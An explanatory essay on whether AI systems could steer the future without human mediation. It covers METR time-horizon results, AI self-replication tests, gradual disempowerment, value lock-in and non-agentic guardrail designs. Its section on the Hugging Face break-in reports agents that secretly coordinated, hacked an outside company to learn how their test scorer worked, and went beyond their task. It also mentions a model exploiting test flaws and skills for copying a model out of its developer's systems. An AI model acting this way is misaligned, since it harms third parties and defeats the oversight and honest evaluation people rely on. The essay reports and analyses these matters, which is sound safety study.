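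The case that steering the future without people requires an agent rests more on analogies than on measurements, though history offers some support. Smallpox spread among people for thousands of years without any planning. Once people understood how it spread, they vaccinated those around each outbreak, and by 1980 they had eradicated it. The virus could adapt only to conditions it had already encountered, so it could not prepare for the vaccination campaign.

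Planners have done less well in other contests with systems that don't plan. Chemists design antibiotics to kill bacteria, but bacteria repeatedly evolve resistance because those that happen to survive a drug leave more descendants. Bacteria can do this without understanding chemistry because they are extremely numerous and reproduce quickly. Plants also came to make up most of the living matter on Earth without planning.

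Agents may well have a long-run advantage over other systems, especially if they can learn and share what they learn. But that doesn't show that only agents can steer the future, which is a much stronger claim. The advantage also matters only where there are agents to compete with. Cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere before Earth had any planners that might have stopped them.

### Planning and goals in separate parts

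The components of agency can be split among different people or systems, though the last premise assumes that one system has them all. One way to divide agency is into goals, an understanding of the situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to act. A navigation app plans a route to the driver's chosen destination. A doctor treating an unconscious patient supplies everything except the goal, which comes from what the patient would have wanted.

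AI developers could divide the work further. One program could store a written goal, another could describe the situation, a third could suggest plans for any goal it receives, and a set of robots could carry them out. None of these parts needs to be an agent. It may be difficult in practice to build a powerful planner that has no goals of its own, since training could introduce some by accident or a developer could add them on purpose. But the idea isn't obviously contradictory, because people often work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it.

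The four parts together would still choose actions based on what they observed, in order to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The whole system is therefore an agent, just as a person and a powerful machine can together be an agent. Dividing the system into parts does not provide a way to steer without agency, but it can make the system easier to inspect and control. If someone can read and rewrite the goal, the system is highly retargetable.

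If a person approves each of the system's plans, that person mediates its effects. If the person only wrote down the goal, and the rest of the system keeps pursuing it after the person's death, the person helped start the system but no longer mediates what it does. The rest of the system is then like an executor carrying out a will, except that an executor is a person.

### What depends on the definition and what depends on the facts

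The table compares five cases. The last column uses Kenton and colleagues' test of whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The production web is imaginary, so its row describes Critch's story.

| | Does it steer? | Does it use information? | Does it plan ahead? | Would it adapt to different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted tray | Yes, towards one end | No | No | No |
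| Thermostat | Yes, towards a temperature | Yes | No | No |
| Natural selection | Yes, towards whatever reproduces best locally | Yes | No | Yes, over generations |
| Walk to a restaurant | Yes, towards the restaurant | Yes | Yes, through the walkers | Yes |
| Production web | Yes, towards more production | Yes | Yes, through the companies | Yes |

People could agree on everything in this table and still disagree about which rows describe agents. The definition of an agent doesn't change what natural selection can do, but it determines whether selection is a counterexample to the claim that steering requires an agent. If adapting to different effects is enough to be an agent, selection is an agent and not a counterexample. If an agent has to plan, selection is a non-agentic system that steers.

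What a system can do without planning is a factual question, and the answer depends on the disturbances it faces. Natural selection prepares organisms well for dangers that recur, such as winters, droughts and parasites, because each one leaves behind the organisms best able to survive it. It cannot prepare them for something that has not happened yet. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck what is now Mexico and wiped out most species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. Some animals survived because they happened to be small or able to live on seeds and decaying matter, but nothing alive then could have deflected the asteroid. In 2022, NASA practised deflecting a dangerous asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into a small, harmless one, which measurably changed its orbit.

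## How far AI systems depend on people in 2026

Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* predicted in 2021 that people might soon build systems that have power over the future without people as building blocks. By late 2026, AI systems could work on their own long enough to break into another company's computers. But they would probably all stop within days if nobody supplied them with electricity, so the forecast has only partly come true.

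### How long they work unaided

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do alone comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them, and is explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives an AI agent over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

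By May 2026, the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November, included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they are best treated as approximate.

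METR stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A time horizon of a week therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for a week without help. People also choose the task, set up the computer and decide how to score the result. The two-week pauses on Mars were a better test of how long a machine keeps going when nobody sends it instructions.

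The tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer must be able to check the answers. The November update added some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Cheating also makes the figures less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the test.

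Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied a lot with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring the training of a model but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

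If METR's working week is the length of task that agents complete half the time, OpenAI's agents come close to that success rate only on tasks less than a tenth as long. The commentator Ramez Naam finds a similar gap at an 80% success rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents reach that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap may arise because METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that specialists could be up to ten times as fast. Even so, the company figures are the better guide to how much an organisation could do without its staff, because they come from work that somebody needed done.

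### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. By mistake, some of them had impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found a way to leave messages for each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers the test asked for, but they acted on the assumption that the scorer would also check how they had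 obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented that check.

OpenAI's staff had built the models, written the test and started the agents, which ran on computers that people maintained. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or chose the steps of the attack, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task. The break-in was therefore a direct effect of the agents' actions, with no human decision in between.

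The later consequences did depend on people. OpenAI opened an investigation, invited outsiders to examine the records and published its own report. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. As with the Morris worm, people's reactions may turn out to matter more than the damage, even though machines did the spreading.

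The agents also organised themselves to some extent. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while that agent was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

However, the incident doesn't settle whether a non-agentic system could have such effects. The group acted through its members, who observed, planned and chose actions to get a passing score. They were therefore agents under any of the definitions that Chan, Kenton or Dennett proposed, whether or not the group itself was one.

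The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they relied on AI systems for much of the analysis, and they warn that these systems were often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the agents' communication. They are still a much better source than most for an event of this kind, because they saw the agents' unedited reasoning and OpenAI did not pay them.

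### What keeps the machines running

An AI model is a file of numbers, and it does nothing unless a computer runs it. Under Flint's dependency test, that computer depends on chip factories, mines and power stations, and people work in all of them.

The chips would not be the first thing to fail. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers describe training a model on 16,384 of them. Over 54 days, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware. Software dealt with nearly all of these stoppages, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Faulty processors caused 148 of the stoppages. At that rate there would be about 1,000 a year:

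148 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 1,000

Even if every fault destroyed a processor, a data centre would lose only about 6% of its processors in a year. Without repairs, it could keep most of them for several years, as long as it had power. But once the power stations stopped, its backup generators would usually have enough fuel for only a day or two. The Mars rover Curiosity, by contrast, would run out of instructions long before it ran out of power.

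An AI system might depend less on people if it could copy itself to other computers. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the skills this would take: obtaining resources, getting a copy of the model out of its developer's systems, installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, later the same year, described rapid improvement on such tests but cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

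Even a model that could do all this would still depend on maintenance workers, though different ones. Copying helps a system survive an attempt to switch it off, which makes it more robust in Flint's sense, but it doesn't help if the electricity fails everywhere.

To do without people altogether, machines would have to mine, build, transport and repair whatever they run on. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this to happen in stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, which could raise output a great deal before robots were good enough to replace them. People would still be needed at this stage, but they would mostly carry out plans made by AI systems. Robot factories that build more robot factories would come later.

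### Who builds the next model

Flint expected people to improve AI systems at every level, which they cannot do with systems made of human minds. AI is now speeding up that work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises an 11-week METR investigation, which found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But human researchers remained in control and mainly used the models as assistants.

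This finding is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but other kinds of spending could have been.

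OpenAI's agents also need help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's earlier figures showed that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both companies therefore still need researchers to produce new models, although each researcher now gets more done.

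### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, examines what would happen to people's influence if machines took over more of this work. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, so replacing people gives institutions less reason to serve them. For example, a government that ruins its taxpayers also ruins itself, but only while it needs their taxes. Once AI can do the work better or more cheaply, competition gives each organisation a reason to replace people, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

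When people lose influence in one area, it also becomes harder for them to resist losing it in others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on lobbying, and governments can then change the laws that protect workers.

Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, but they still need people to run almost everything except the oil industry. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over long periods and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how strong it is.

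In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and supervising it to become a growing part of human work. They argue that companies have good commercial reasons to keep control of AI, because a system nobody can control is of little use to a business. If they are right, institutions will still need people, though for different tasks.

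Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that competition would gradually eliminate human supervision too once the systems became reliable enough, because supervision takes time and money. People who only approve the systems' proposals may also have less bargaining power than people who can stop production by staying at home.

OpenAI's figures from 2026 give some support to each side. The time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, though much of the increase came after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This is only a survey answer, but the researchers' own jobs are among those the agents might replace.

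People can still slow the process down if they act together. In 2021, Flint saw no gap between the pace at which companies were introducing AI and the pace that ordinary economic incentives would produce, and took this as a sign that nobody was coordinating. A small gap has appeared since. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 over safety and security concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported. Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it. A two-week pause at one company is weak evidence of coordination, but it shows that the companies are not yet bound to do whatever competition favours.

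### Wishes that outlast people

Institutions have depended on living people in another way, because the dead cannot carry out their own plans. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young married tradesmen over the next two hundred years. As apprenticeship declined, suitable borrowers became scarce, and the managers found other uses for much of the money. Franklin's wishes influenced how the money was used for two centuries, but only through people who kept reinterpreting them.

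*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI as capable as people could change this dependence on people. A machine can store a description of someone's values, copy it without error and act on those values. It does not age or hand over to a successor with different ideas. If its behaviour seemed to drift, other copies could compare it with the original.

Copying is the easiest part to check. Suppose an archive keeps seven copies of each bit, any copy has a one in a thousand chance of changing in a year, and once a year a machine restores all seven to the majority version. The bit is lost only if at least four copies change in the same year. The chance of this is about

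35 × (1/1000)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹

or one in 29 billion, where 35 is the number of ways to choose four copies out of seven. Each extra pair of copies makes the chance hundreds of times smaller. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it does not cover a war that destroys the whole archive.

Keeping a text intact is much easier than applying it. An AI in charge of Franklin's fund would have had to decide what to do when there were no more apprentices, and the models did worst at this kind of judgement in METR's November tests. The AI would also have needed machines that could maintain themselves, and enough power to resist anyone trying to replace it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with these advantages could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years.

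In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill (2025) points out that death has limited how long any ruler or set of values could stay in control, and that advanced AI could remove this limit. He argues that such lasting control is likely enough to affect what people should do now, though he does not claim it is inevitable. Whether it would be power without agency depends on how it worked. A machine that interpreted Franklin's will and acted on it for a thousand years would be an agent, even though the written will was not.

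### A predictor without goals

Some researchers would prefer to build powerful AI that is not an agent. Bengio and colleagues proposed one such design, Scientist AI, which has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, which is still a research programme.

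Bengio and colleagues also want to use the design as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance of harm by averaging over the theories that fit the data:

*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(theory) × *P*(harm if the theory is true)

For example, suppose one theory has a probability of 80% and gives the action a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A rival theory has a probability of 20% and gives it a 30% chance. The average is

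0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.061

or about 6%. If the limit were 1%, the guardrail would block the action, whereas a system that trusted only the likelier theory would let it through.

A guardrail that automatically blocks actions would be a non-agentic system that affects the world without human mediation. Its power would be limited because it could prevent some things from happening but would do nothing to bring the world back to a good state once something had gone wrong. People would also have to decide in advance what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

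A system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. They can react to a prediction even if it describes an imagined world without the system.

It is harder to prevent other people from turning the predictor into an agent. Somebody could ask it which of several actions would most likely make them rich, have a program carry out the best one, feed in the result and ask again. The predictor would still have no goals, but the whole arrangement would be an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will keep doing this because agents are more useful, and because a system that can choose what to look at and try also learns better. Bengio and colleagues accept that a safe design cannot by itself prevent such misuse, and think that preventing it would also require laws and other social safeguards.

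Developers already build agents in a similar way. The models behind the break-in at Hugging Face began as text predictors, and OpenAI turned them into agents by training them further and connecting them to software that carried out the actions they chose.
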